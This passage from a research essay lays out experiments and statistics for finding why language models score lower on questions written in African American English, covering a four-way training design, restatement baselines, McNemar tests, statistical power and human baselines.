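| Tuning on standard text only, or on mixed text | Mixed text closes most of the gap | Mixed text closes little of it | Mixed text helps if it teaches equal answers | No change |
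| Dialect, or matched noise | Similar losses | Dialect does more harm | Dialect does more harm | Dialect does more harm |
| Dialect question, or a person's restatement in standard English | Restating recovers the loss | Restating recovers the loss | Restating recovers the loss | Restating recovers nothing |
| Dialect text with or without a statement of who wrote it | No change | No change | The score changes | No change |

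No single row can separate the explanations. Comparing dialect with matched noise, as Lin and colleagues did with ReDial, can show that dialect does more harm than unfamiliar text in general, but three of the explanations predict that result. Tuning mismatch predicts similar losses from dialect and noise only if every departure from the tuning text does about equal harm.

The restatement comparison singles out an altered task. A fluent speaker reads only the dialect question, without seeing the original, and writes it out in standard English. If A_S, A_R and A_D are a model's accuracies on the standard, restated and dialect questions, the dialect gap splits into two parts:

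A_S − A_D = (A_S − A_R) + (A_R − A_D).

The first bracket measures the drop caused by content that the dialect version lost or changed, and the second measures the drop caused by its wording. If the scores were 82%, 80% and 74%, for example, lost or changed content would account for 2 of the 8 points and wording for 6. People who restate questions also make mistakes, so another group should restate the standard questions, and the score on those should replace A_S. Someone carefully restating a faulty question may also guess what it meant and repair it, which would make the first bracket too small.

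Telling a model that the writer is Black adds little if it has already inferred this from the dialect. A statement that contradicts a likely stereotype, such as "A professor wrote this question", would be a better test, and its effect should be compared with that of a neutral sentence of the same length. The statement should go before both versions of each question, because it might make a model answer more carefully whatever the dialect. If it raises only the dialect score, the model was probably treating the writer differently. If it changes nothing, this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because models can respond differently to a stated identity and to a dialect.

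### One base model, trained four ways

The first two rows of the table require a training experiment. It should start from a base model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, using a checkpoint saved before its developers mixed in instruction data. Researchers would then continue pretraining one copy on 200 million tokens of standard English and another on 180 million tokens of standard English plus 20 million of African American English.

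Next, they would instruction-tune each copy in two ways. One set of 20,000 prompts would be entirely in standard English. In the other set, speakers of African American English would rewrite 2,000 of the prompts in that dialect, with the answers unchanged. This gives four chatbots that have all seen the same amount of text.

The standard text that the dialect replaces in pretraining should be equally informal and cover similar topics. Otherwise the experiment could measure the benefit of training on casual writing rather than on the dialect. Each chatbot should answer the test questions with and without written reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that reasoning could hide a change in a model's behaviour that was obvious once reasoning was off.

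Seegmiller and Preum have already varied the tuning prompts alone. Painter and colleagues come closest to the full design, but they instruction-tuned only models that had already undergone dialect pretraining. They also used different data for their two tuning routes, and they call for a controlled ablation, which changes one factor at a time.

The dialect text would be hard to find, because people would have to pick it out from many false matches. C4 has an estimated 58,000 suitable documents, which at 350 tokens each would supply the 20 million tokens. The base model's training data will also include some dialect, so the experiment can show whether more coverage helps but not how a model trained on no dialect would behave.

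Researchers could compare the chatbots directly with a small classifier built from the same base. They would fine-tune each of the two pretrained copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 20,000 labelled examples, of which either none or 2,000 would be in dialect. The chatbots would answer the same test questions in words.

### Reading invented results

The table shows four invented sets of results. Each number is a dialect gap in percentage points.

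| Continued pretraining | Instruction tuning | Tuning matters | Pretraining matters | Both needed | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Standard | Mixed | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixed | Standard | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the "tuning matters" column, mixed tuning lowers the gap by 6 points, from 8 to 2 after standard pretraining and from 7 to 1 after mixed pretraining. Mixed pretraining lowers it by only 1 point with either kind of tuning. These results would favour tuning mismatch as the explanation. In the next column, mixed pretraining lowers the gap by 5 points and mixed tuning by 1, which would favour thin pretraining coverage.

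The "both needed" column shows why the design has to test the two stages in combination. Mixed tuning lowers the gap by 1 point after standard pretraining but by 5 after mixed pretraining, as would happen if tuning helped the model use what it had learned about the dialect in pretraining. If researchers instead ran two separate experiments, changing one stage of the all-standard model in each, they would find a drop of only 1 point both times and might conclude that neither stage matters.

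If neither stage helps, the most likely causes are that the task changed or that the models treated the writer differently, and the last two rows of the first table can distinguish between these. The models might also have seen too little dialect, so it would be worth training another version with more.

Suppose that pretraining matters for the chatbot as in the table, and that 2,000 dialect examples reduce the classifier's gap from 12 points to 3 after standard pretraining. The same number of dialect prompts reduces the chatbot's gap only from 8 points to 7. The classifier's gap shrinks by 8 points more than the chatbot's (9 − 1), which suggests that the two gaps have different main causes. If both gaps shrank by similar amounts, the chatbot would seem to have kept the classifiers' weakness.

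All the classifier's dialect examples come from the tested task, while the chatbot's are spread over many tasks, which complicates the comparison. Fine-tuning another copy of the chatbot on the classifier's examples, written as prompts, would show how much this difference matters.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Pairs that a model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, don't affect the dialect gap. Let b be the number of pairs it gets right only in standard English and c the number it gets right only in dialect. With n pairs in total, the gap is (b − c)/n.

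McNemar's test treats each disagreeing pair as a coin toss and checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, recommends no new method but packages the standard ones, including an exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. With more, the usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Researchers who run several tests need a stricter threshold. With Holm's correction, which Lin and colleagues used, the smallest of five p-values has to be below 0.01.

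A study should report b and c as well as the gap. A model with b = 36 and c = 0 has the same gap as one with b = 91 and c = 55, but the second model's answers are much less stable. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a word-swapping edit that changed about fifty answers per model but barely changed accuracy. Some answers also change when a model receives the same question twice, so the experiment needs a null test like Kaplan's, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model.

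A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is robust. In ReDial, the smaller Llama 3 had a gap of 0.9 points, which wasn't significant. If the model answered only one version correctly in 12% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to nearly 3 points. The model could have no gap or one as large as o1's, which was 2.6 points and significant.

Researchers can support a claim of robustness by choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the gap lies inside it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) does this for methods of choosing video frames, with a margin of 5 points either way. That margin would be too wide for dialect, where many gaps are smaller than 5 points. With a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point, a measured gap would have to be below about 0.4 points to pass.

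### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a model answers ReDial's 1,216 pairs and 12% of them, or 146, disagree, with b = 91 and c = 55. The gap is 36/1,216, or 3.0 points. Its standard error is

√[(0.12 − 0.03²)/1,216] = 0.0099,

or about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. McNemar's statistic is 8.4, and the p-value is about 0.004. ReDial is therefore large enough to detect a gap of this size in one model.

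This experiment is too small to compare the gaps of two models reliably. If each gap has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. If new training data reduced the true gap from 3 points to 1, the experiment would find a significant change only about 30% of the time. Even if the training closed the gap completely, the experiment would miss the improvement more than 40% of the time.

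Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ in 80% of experiments:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ².

V is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a 3-point gap in one model, V is about 0.119 and n is about 1,040 questions. For a 2-point difference between two models' gaps, V is about 0.24 and n is about 4,700 questions, nearly four times the size of ReDial.

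The crossed design reduces the standard error of each stage's average effect from 1.4 points to about 1, because all four chatbots contribute to the estimate. But the "both needed" result depends on a difference between two differences, 5 − 1 = 4 points, which has a standard error of about 2, so it would be barely significant.

Researchers can reduce these errors without writing more questions. The chatbots all answer the same pairs, so it is better to subtract their results pair by pair than to treat the gaps as independent. If the results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.4 points to 1. Averaging several answers to each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that ReDial includes,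 pairing and averaging together cut the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Training is another source of error, because models trained in the same way can turn out differently, as the hundred BERT classifiers did. If the gap varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the difference between two single runs would rise from 1.4 points to 2.0. Adding more questions wouldn't reduce this extra error, so the test would need several training runs of each version.

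The questions aren't fully independent either, because just 13 speakers rewrote all of ReDial's questions, about 94 each. If results on questions by the same speaker had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard errors would be nearly 40% larger.

Small experiments can also get the direction of an effect wrong. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from the 900 in the video study, 36% of the sets showed an effect in the opposite direction to the overall one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that language-processing experiments are often too small, which also makes exaggerated results more likely. ReDial's four tasks have only 240 to 362 questions each, so a gap on a single task has a standard error of about 2 points under the same assumptions.

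### Threats that more questions won't remove

A test can be too easy or too hard to show a change. If a chatbot scores 99% in standard English and 98% in dialect, even perfect training can raise the dialect score by only two points. Questions of medium difficulty are better, but researchers should choose them with a different model. If they kept only questions the tested model had answered correctly in standard English, its score could only stay the same or fall in dialect, so chance alone would produce a gap.

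A gap can also arise if a model has memorised the standard questions. Lin and colleagues replaced function names in the programming problems to make memorisation less useful, but new questions would be safer.

Writing new questions would also let researchers measure the effect of rewriting. In most datasets of this kind, the standard version comes first, so any damage from rewriting falls on the dialect version. Speakers could instead write half of the new questions in dialect first and then put them into standard English. If dialect lowers the score by d points and rewriting lowers it by r, the gap between the standard and dialect scores is d + r for questions first written in standard English and d − r for questions first written in dialect. For example, if the gaps were 6 and 2 points, d would be 4 and r would be 2. This assumes that rewriting does equal damage in both directions, which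 researchers could check with restatements.

The most important missing baseline is human accuracy on ReDial's problems, which Lin and colleagues don't report. People fluent in both the dialect and Standard English should answer questions in each, with nobody seeing both versions of the same question. If they also score 3 points lower in dialect, a model's 3-point gap is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

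The readers have to be fluent in African American English, because many English speakers find it hard to understand, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. Even fluent readers may have learned mathematics mostly in standard English, so part of any gap in their scores between the two dialects could reflect practice rather than faulty questions.

The human baseline would need to be large. Suppose people answer 85% of the questions correctly in each version, and their mistakes in the two versions are unrelated. They would then get exactly one version right in about 25.5% of the pairs (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). With 1,216 pairs, the difference in human accuracy between the versions would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Having more people answer each question would reduce that error.

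### What outsiders can test on closed models

Anyone who can send questions to a chatbot can compare its answers to questions in dialect with its answers to questions that contain noise, were restated by people, or include statements about the writer. These tests can show that a gap comes partly from faulty questions or from how the model treats writers, but they can't separate tuning mismatch from thin pretraining coverage.

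If a closed chatbot doesn't report the probability it assigns to the user's text, researchers have to match the noise using an open model's perplexity, which may not fit the closed model well. Kaplan notes that companies can also update a model without changing its name. Researchers should therefore send the standard and dialect questions in random order over the same period.

If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, outsiders can compare extra tuning on standard prompts with extra tuning on a mix of standard and dialect prompts. If the mix worked better, that would show that dialect examples help, but not that their absence from the original tuning data caused the gap. Outsiders need access to both the base model and the tuned one to compare them, and they need to be able to train the model themselves to vary the dialect in pretraining.

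Yang points out that training may widen or narrow dialect gaps in commercial systems in ways that outsiders can't check. Developers of these systems could run the crossed experiment on a small model of their own and publish the four gaps and the values of b and c without releasing any training data.
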